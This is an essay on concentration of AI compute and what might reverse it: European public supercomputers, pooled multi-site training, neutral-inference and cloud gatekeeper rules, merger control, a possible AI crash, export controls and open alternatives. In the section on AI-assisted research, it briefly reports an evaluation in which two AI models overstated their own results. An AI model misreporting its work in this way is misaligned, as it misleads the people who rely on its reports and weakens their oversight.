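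Simpson presents the work as proof that public infrastructure can sustain "frontier scale", but it reaches that scale only in its number of parameters. For JUPITER alone, 2.5% of capacity is 600 chips. At the speed the consortium reached, these could do about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, twice as much as Marin's run. Even if EuroHPC's whole network were five times as large as JUPITER, the same share would provide about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, or around a 60th of what Astra probably took.

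Domyn may have more compute of its own. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* reports that Domyn has a cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is about 13,000 H100-equivalents, over 20 times the allocation on JUPITER if the Commission gave Domyn no other machines. Using the cluster for this model could make it much stronger, but the model would then be less useful as evidence of what public compute can do.

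The Commission wants the model to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. That seems most plausible for smaller languages such as Maltese, which earn commercial developers little money. A public model could also protect users against losing access to private ones. Clubic mentions that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were temporarily unavailable to foreigners in 2026, and some of the companies that release open weights have begun keeping their best models closed. A government that paid for a new open model every year could keep a reasonably good one available whatever those companies decided. That would limit how much they could charge for older capabilities, though not for the newest ones.

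### Could Europe match the frontier by joining its machines?

Europe struggles in large part because its chips are scattered. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines whether training models across multiple sites could help. It covers three obstacles but notes that a lack of European capital is a bigger cause of the gap than any of them.

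Few places in Europe can supply enough electrical power for a giant data center, and connecting one to the grid takes years. Utilities are usually more willing to supply several smaller sites. The owners of these sites can also apply in several countries at once instead of waiting in one national queue. If a training run can shift work between sites, each site can use less electricity when its local grid is under strain.

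Multi-site training would also be easier politically, because governments that each want to host a data center find it hard to agree on one location. Spreading the machines lets more of them benefit. Countries outside the EU could join with a smaller commitment, and EuroHPC JU already provides a way to buy and manage shared machines.

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents operating at the start of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Known and likely projects would bring Europe to about 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States to at least 19.4 million. Europe's total would rise from about an eleventh of the American total to at most about a sixth, but the gap between them would grow more than twelvefold.

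These totals are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's, which put OpenAI alone at 1.74 million at the end of 2025. RAND probably counts fewer sites, so comparing its 123,000 with OpenAI's total would be misleading. The ratio between the regions is more reliable. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a similar ratio, with about 75% of the world's AI compute in the United States and 5% in the EU.

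Joining the machines would still make a big difference to the largest model Europe could train. If all 123,000 H100-equivalents worked on a single model for 100 days at 30% of their peak speed, they could do:

123,000 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, and about a fifth of the estimate for Astra. No single European site could supply nearly that much. JUPITER would supply about 6 × 10²⁵ if it worked on nothing else. Microsoft trained one of its own models on 8,192 GB200 chips, according to Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers. JUPITER has only slightly more capacity than those chips.

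But every owner of a European AI cluster would have to stop its other work for more than three months, and many are private companies with customers to serve. The gigafactories would raise the limit. Together, all seven at their minimum size could do about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, roughly as much as Astra took. But they would reach that size around 2029, and they would belong to seven different consortia and have sold most of their time to others.

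Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend preparing for multi-site training now. Their suggestions include surveying spare grid capacity and the fiber cables between countries, approving sites in advance, and clarifying how data-protection law applies to training across borders. These steps seem sensible because they would cost little compared with the chips, and most would also help ordinary data centers.

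The Paris Peace Forum is more optimistic, arguing that mid-sized powers could develop competitive frontier models if they pooled their compute, talent and data. They could afford a single training run. The €2 billion that the EU and its members are ready to spend on the first phase of the gigafactories is at least twice Infobae's estimate of the cost of Astra's run. Paying for the rest of a frontier developer's computing would be harder. The whole gigafactory programme, including public and private money, comes to about $34 billion over several years, which is less than OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 alone.

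A coalition could perhaps train one model near the frontier by copying published methods, but it would soon fall behind. To keep up, it would have to spend tens of billions of dollars a year, let one organisation decide how to use nearly all of it, and pay enough to attract researchers from the leading companies. No present programme comes close to this. The money governments and donors have offered can buy research access many times over and a useful public model every year, but not lasting parity with the frontier.

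### Does the money just go back to the same suppliers?

Critics object that public compute strengthens the companies it is supposed to counterbalance. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* argues that Europe's large investments in infrastructure favour certain providers. The evidence for this is strong. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. GovExec (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among NAIRR's partners. Marin also had to switch to Nvidia's chips to use the Huangs' donation.

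A public programme can't avoid these suppliers for now, since nobody in Europe makes comparable chips in large numbers. The tender encourages bidders to include European chips in the second phase if good ones exist by then. The software terms are more demanding, and bidders should have a European system running within four years of opening.

Nvidia earned money from JUPITER, but it doesn't choose which projects run there. While memory and packaging remain scarce, a chip that goes to a university is probably one that a hyperscaler would otherwise have bought, so Nvidia would have been paid either way. Public buying can therefore change who uses the chips, even though it doesn't weaken Nvidia's hold on the market. The effect is small now because the programmes are small. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* notes that large American technology companies plan to spend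 more than $600 billion on data centers in 2026 alone, about 20 times Europe's total.

The objection is stronger when a supplier keeps control after the sale or donation. Companies that lend machines to NAIRR can withdraw them, and the Huangs' grant to Marin covers only the coming year. Governments can also restrict access. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department require licences for using American chips remotely, as The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) explains. A country that owns its machines is safer from such a rule than one that rents them abroad, but it would still need American permission to buy replacements.

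## What else could reverse the concentration?

Governments are unlikely to outspend the leading companies, but they could change the terms on which those companies sell compute and models. New technology could make huge budgets less useful, or investors could stop funding them. AI-assisted research and export controls, by contrast, mostly help the companies already ahead.

### Equal access to models and clouds

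A company that sells an AI model to other businesses often competes with them too. Anthropic, for example, sells model access to companies that make coding tools and also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. Such a provider could hold back its rivals by giving them slower or less capable service, without changing its prices.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when this would pay. One provider serves several rival apps and runs an app of its own. It gives its own app better service if:

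α × m × s_U × [(1 − s_U) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is what the provider gains from having the better app. α is the share of an app's quality that depends on the AI model behind it, m is the provider's profit margin, s_U is its app's market share and s is each rival's share. The right side is the income it loses when rivals leave. Each rival pays p for access, ρ is the chance that a rival is active, q is the quality of its service, and η measures how readily rivals leave when service gets worse.

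Suppose α is 0.5, m is 2, s_U is 0.5 and s is 0.2, which makes the left side 0.35. If p is 0.5 and ρ equals q, the right side is 0.5 × η. When η is 0.5, the provider would lose only 0.25 in fees by favouring its own app, so it does. When η is 1, it would lose 0.5, so it treats everyone equally.

Rules that make switching easier therefore protect rivals, but a cap on access fees could hurt them. With η at 1, cutting p from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the loss to 0.3, and poor service becomes profitable again. A government that regulated the price would also have to regulate quality.

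Besanson proposes four "Neutral Inference" rules. Providers would have to give rivals the same quality of service as their own products, disclose how their assistants choose between services, offer fair and non-discriminatory terms, and be open about who gets restricted models. The last rule responds to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. Safety can justify such a restriction, but it also gives the partners a capability their competitors can't buy, and competition among ordinary models doesn't remove that advantage.

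A drawback of the equal-quality rule is that a provider might comply partly by improving its own app less. In the example, 0.25 of the 0.35 comes from making the provider's own app better, and only 0.10 from winning customers who leave a rival's worsened app. The theory also assumes a single provider, whereas real customers can choose among at least three large ones, and software that passes requests to different models makes switching easier. Besanson ranks Google and OpenAI as having the strongest incentives to discriminate, but the ranking rests partly on judgement and doesn't show that either has mistreated anyone.

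Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing from the regulation of electricity companies, which in the United States must charge similar customers similar prices. They would also look at early access, such as when OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors could. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) similarly argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of the infrastructure will determine who gets to build AI applications.

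These remedies would mostly help companies that build on other people's models. Companies that want to train their own models need fair access to cloud computing services. The European Union is closest to acting on this. Its Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that businesses depend on to reach customers. According to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), both companies' cloud services should count as gatekeepers even though they miss the law's size thresholds.

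CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported on 30 November that a final decision was due within weeks. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech* (2026). They would have to make their clouds work with competitors' services, let customers move their data and stop favouring their own products. In Besanson's terms, these changes would raise η. Amazon says competition in Europe is already healthy, and Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google's growing cloud business.

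The penalties so far have been small for companies of this size. Bloomberg counts three fines under the law, totaling €1.59 billion, or about $1.8 billion. In written testimony to the US Senate, West (2026) put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $130.65 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the four companies spend the total of the fines in little more than a day.

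Better terms also don't create more chips, so a newcomer that can move freely between Amazon and Microsoft still has to outbid OpenAI for scarce machines. The rules would be making a real difference to training if small developers started getting large blocks of chips at the same prices and with the same delivery dates as laboratories partly owned by the cloud companies.

### Limits on investments and takeovers

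Cloud companies get back part of what they invest in AI laboratories as revenue. Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Amazon for compute, and Amazon counts the payment as revenue. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, reports that the rising value of the Anthropic stake also added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Drawing on a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Sharma argues that these deals tie the most promising laboratories to the companies they might otherwise displace, and wants regulators to make the cloud companies unwind their holdings.

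But the same money helped OpenAI and Anthropic become serious competitors to Google. A ban on exclusive contracts looks better than a ban on investment, because a laboratory could keep the funding and still change suppliers. The market has already moved somewhat in this direction, since OpenAI now rents from several clouds and Anthropic rents from SpaceX as well as its own investors.

American enforcement has been weak. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. Dreid (2026), in *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, reports that a federal judge dismissed their antitrust claim in September 2026, although Microsoft failed to move the case to arbitration. The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, explains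 that the inquiry concerns risks to consumers, not the cloud partnerships the agency studied earlier. Sharma, however, mentions reports that the FTC is also looking at Microsoft's AI and cloud practices.

Merger control has a different problem because large companies can take over a startup without formally buying it. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a rival chip designer, and hired some of its executives. Google paid $2.4 billion for the assets and staff of Windsurf, which made AI coding tools. Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) describes such deals as a way to avoid antitrust review, though American authorities are investigating some of them.

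Korinek and Vipra want authorities to have stronger powers to stop acquisitions in advance, because a buyer that has learned a startup's secrets can't unlearn them if a court later reverses the deal. Authorities could also treat a large licence combined with the hiring of a company's leaders as a merger. Neither step would save a startup that couldn't afford to train its next model, and Inflection may have given up for that reason. Merger control does more to preserve competitors that could survive on their own. If authorities blocked a deal and the startup then released a successful product independently, that would be good evidence that merger control had worked.

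### When extra compute stops paying

Leading firms would have less reason to spend so much if additional compute earned them less. Suppose each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds v to its yearly profit. If the developer spends S on compute at price c, its profit from this spending is:

v × log₁₀(S / c) − S

This is highest when:

S = v / ln 10 ≈ 0.43 × v

A developer for which a tenfold increase in training compute is worth $100 billion a year would spend about $43 billion. If the increase were worth only $10 billion, the developer would spend $4.3 billion, which many more companies could match. Under these assumptions, cheaper chips don't reduce the leaders' spending, because they buy more chips for the same money, but the leaders would spend less if customers stopped paying extra for better models.

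v includes customers taken from rivals, so it can stay high even when the technical improvement is small. This is why diminishing returns in a laboratory's test results may not reduce its budget.

Returns to some kinds of compute seem to have fallen. Grok 4 wasn't clearly better than models that used less compute, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ FLOP. But both facts are about individual training runs. Developers have put more compute into experiments and reinforcement learning, and their total spending has kept rising.

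Customers are also becoming less willing to pay for the best model every time. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models handled more than a third of AI tokens, up from 23% a year earlier. Microsoft and Meta have cut their own use of Claude to save money. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew by about 50% in a single quarter, to $16.8 billion, so many customers are evidently sending easy work to cheap models and still paying for the best ones when they need them.

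The clearest sign of diminishing returns would be a leading developer cutting its research and training budget while its revenue was still growing. If revenue were falling too, the cuts might only mean that the developer had run out of money.

### Methods and chips that favour smaller developers

A new training method narrows the gap only if it helps small developers more than large ones. If one developer has ten times another's compute, and a method makes the smaller developer five times as efficient but the larger one only twice as efficient, the effective ratio falls from 10:1 to 4:1. Methods for training over slow connections are a partial example, because a company that already has fast connections gains less from them. Most improvements help everyone who knows about them, and the leading developers keep many of theirs secret.

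Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring companies to disclose how they design their models. This would give followers the leaders' methods without having to discover them, but it would also help dangerous users and reduce the reward for doing the research. The leaders would also still have far more compute for applying the same methods.

More chip suppliers would weaken Nvidia, but not necessarily the companies that train models. All chip designers face shortages of memory and packaging, so a new designer's chips may replace Nvidia's without adding much to the world's supply. The leading model developers can also buy the new chips, as Anthropic was due to do with Google's TPUs. Nvidia can also afford more deals like the one with Groq.

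New suppliers could matter more if, like Huawei, they didn't rely on TSMC's factories. Falling rental prices would suggest that supply was catching up with demand. To tell whether concentration was also falling, one would have to check whether the extra chips were going to developers outside the leading five.

### Would a crash spread the hardware around?

A fall in AI investment could stop the leaders' budgets from growing and leave cheap machines for others to buy. The sums at risk are large. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on data centers will average 3.63% of GDP between 2025 and 2032. Spending on railroad building was 2.24% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890.

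Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like the ones that hit the railroads could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Three earlier busts support his warning. Kshirsagar describes them in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, and all three ended with fewer owners.

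| Boom | What happened to ownership after the bust | How long the equipment lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American track by the early 1900s | Decades |
| Electricity | Regional monopolies took over | 40 to 50 years |
| Telecoms | A handful of large carriers bought up bankrupt competitors | Much of the 1990s fiber is still in use |

The public still benefited, because farmers, factories and websites went on using the equipment for decades. Regulation eventually stopped the railroads and electricity companies from charging whatever they liked. The owners knew little about their customers' businesses and seldom competed with them, but a cloud company can see which AI applications are popular and launch its own. Kshirsagar adds that AI chips last only one to three years, so a bust in 2027 would leave two-year-old H100s "comparatively worthless".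 The AI critic Gary Marcus also warns in Fortune (2026) that most chips lose value as better ones come out.

This is probably too pessimistic about old chips. Suppose somebody buys 100,000 H100s from a bankrupt company at a tenth of an assumed original price of $30,000 each. They would cost $300 million. Running them for 100 days at 30% of their peak speed would provide:

100,000 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

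That is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power bill would be about $27 million. A government or a newcomer with cash ready could get a serious training cluster this way. The buildings and their grid connections would also outlast the chips.

Wheeler worries about who would have the cash, and recent events support that concern. When AI shares fell in the first week of November 2026, CoreWeave lost 15.4% and other small cloud companies also did badly, while Alphabet, Google's parent, rose 2.1% (Baker 2026, *On the Money*). By 25 November, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds had reached almost 18% (Reuters, *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*). At 18%, borrowing $10 billion would cost $1.8 billion a year in interest, while a richer competitor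 that could borrow the same amount at 5% would pay $500 million.

The largest companies are also vulnerable to a crash. Krugman notes in *After the Bubble Bursts* that hyperscalers' shares had fallen 27% from their peak, and Reuters reports that insurance against default by Oracle and Alphabet had become more expensive than ever. The hyperscalers' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would lose value in a crash. But the hyperscalers have other profitable businesses, whereas the two laboratories depend much more on investors. Bloomberg Opinion puts the laboratories' expected spending on computing at $1.3 trillion through 2030. If investors stopped funding them, the laboratories might have to sell themselves to the companies that already rent them their chips.

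Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University is more hopeful. He tells Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that a crash would be an opportunity for reform if lawmakers prepare for it now. This is compatible with Wheeler's warning, since both want governments to act before the crash. A rule to stop hyperscalers from buying every bankrupt competitor, for example, would do little if it came after the sales. Governments would also have to find buyers in a weak economy if Krugman is right that a burst bubble would cause a recession and a slow recovery. The crash would spread capability if universities, public programmes or new companies ended up with CoreWeave's machines, but concentrate it if Microsoft or Amazon bought them.

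### AI that speeds up its owner's research

Whether AI-assisted research makes a leading laboratory's lead grow depends on how quickly others copy it. In a simple version:

monthly change in lead = (k − d) × lead

Here k is how much faster the leader advances for each month it is ahead, and d is the share of the lead that followers eliminate each month by copying. Nobody has measured k or d, but suppose the lead is six months and k is 0.05, so better AI makes the leader 30% faster. If d is 0.08, the lead shrinks to about 2.9 months after two years. If the leader hides its methods well enough to cut d to 0.02, the lead instead grows to about 12 months.

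The best direct test so far suggests that AI is not yet very good at the inventive part of this work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of inventive ability.

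One task isn't enough to settle the question, and a laboratory could spend far more than thousands of dollars on such a search. AI can also speed up research without inventing anything. Korinek and Vipra note that AI was producing more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024, and coding tools have improved a lot since.

Outside developers can rent most of the same models the leading companies use, which should keep the gap between them from growing too fast. The leaders' advantage comes from the models they hold back and from how much compute they have. A small, unusually clever team can sometimes make up for having fewer chips. If AI did most of the research, a company with more chips could run more AI researchers, and the small team's cleverness would no longer make up the difference.

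Korinek and Vipra propose giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' most intelligent tools. But a model good enough to speed up AI research may also be dangerous in other ways, as Anthropic argued when it withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. If laboratories used models internally for longer before releasing them, and followers fell further behind, that would suggest that withholding models was concentrating capability.

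### Chip controls

American export controls deliberately widen the gap between American and Chinese developers. For years Chinese laboratories could get around limits on importing Nvidia's chips by renting them in other countries. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, data centers need a licence for advanced AI chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

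The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. Between releases, a developer's best model falls further behind as the frontier moves. If progress at the frontier is steady:

average lag = lag on release day + half the time between releases

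If a developer releases a model every six months, and each is six months behind the frontier at release, the developer is nine months behind on average. If it releases one a year instead, the average lag rises to 12 months, even if each model is still only six months behind at release. With less compute, new models would probably be further behind at release too.

If Chinese open-weight models come out less often, the American startups that build on them become more dependent on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which can then charge more. The controls therefore make the commercial market more concentrated, though their other benefits, such as limiting China's military use of AI, may justify this.

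Over a longer period, export controls on chips could help reverse the concentration by ensuring that Chinese companies have a reason to buy domestic chips. A Chinese manufacturer selling competitive AI chips abroad in large numbers would be the most important new supplier in years. American limits on access to models could also push customers towards alternatives. Fortune reports that the Trump administration has restricted access to the most advanced American models, and that Anthropic's customers may look elsewhere to avoid being cut off.

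### Do alternatives have to match the frontier?

The leaders' advantage may matter less than it seems. The Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, concludes that alternatives "do not depend on matching the frontier". Vance-Law and Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study these alternatives and looked at nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They accept that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but find working alternatives everywhere else.

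This argument is convincing for tasks with a fixed standard. A hospital that wants to transcribe notes without sending them to an outside company needs a model that transcribes accurately, and gains little if the model can also prove theorems. The same is true of many office tasks, research on how models work, and services in languages that large companies neglect. Companies' growing use of open-weight models suggests that much paid work is already of this kind.

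The report's evidence is weaker on how widely people use the alternatives. A working system can have very few users, and the systems' builders wrote the report's three case studies. Many alternatives also need somebody to keep releasing open-weight models good enough to build on.

A good-enough model is not sufficient where people compete against each other, as in financial trading, because a rival may have a better one. A company defending its network also needs to find flaws before attackers do, and Kimi K3's poor results in the American and British hacking tests showed how far behind an open-weight model can be.

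The race between the leading developers is also a contest of this kind. OpenAI sets its pace mainly by watching Anthropic and Google, and a hospital's transcription system gives it no reason to slow down. Alternatives could still affect its decisions if they took enough ordinary customers to reduce the money available for the next model. So far, the leaders' revenue has grown even though ordinary customers have moved some of their work elsewhere.
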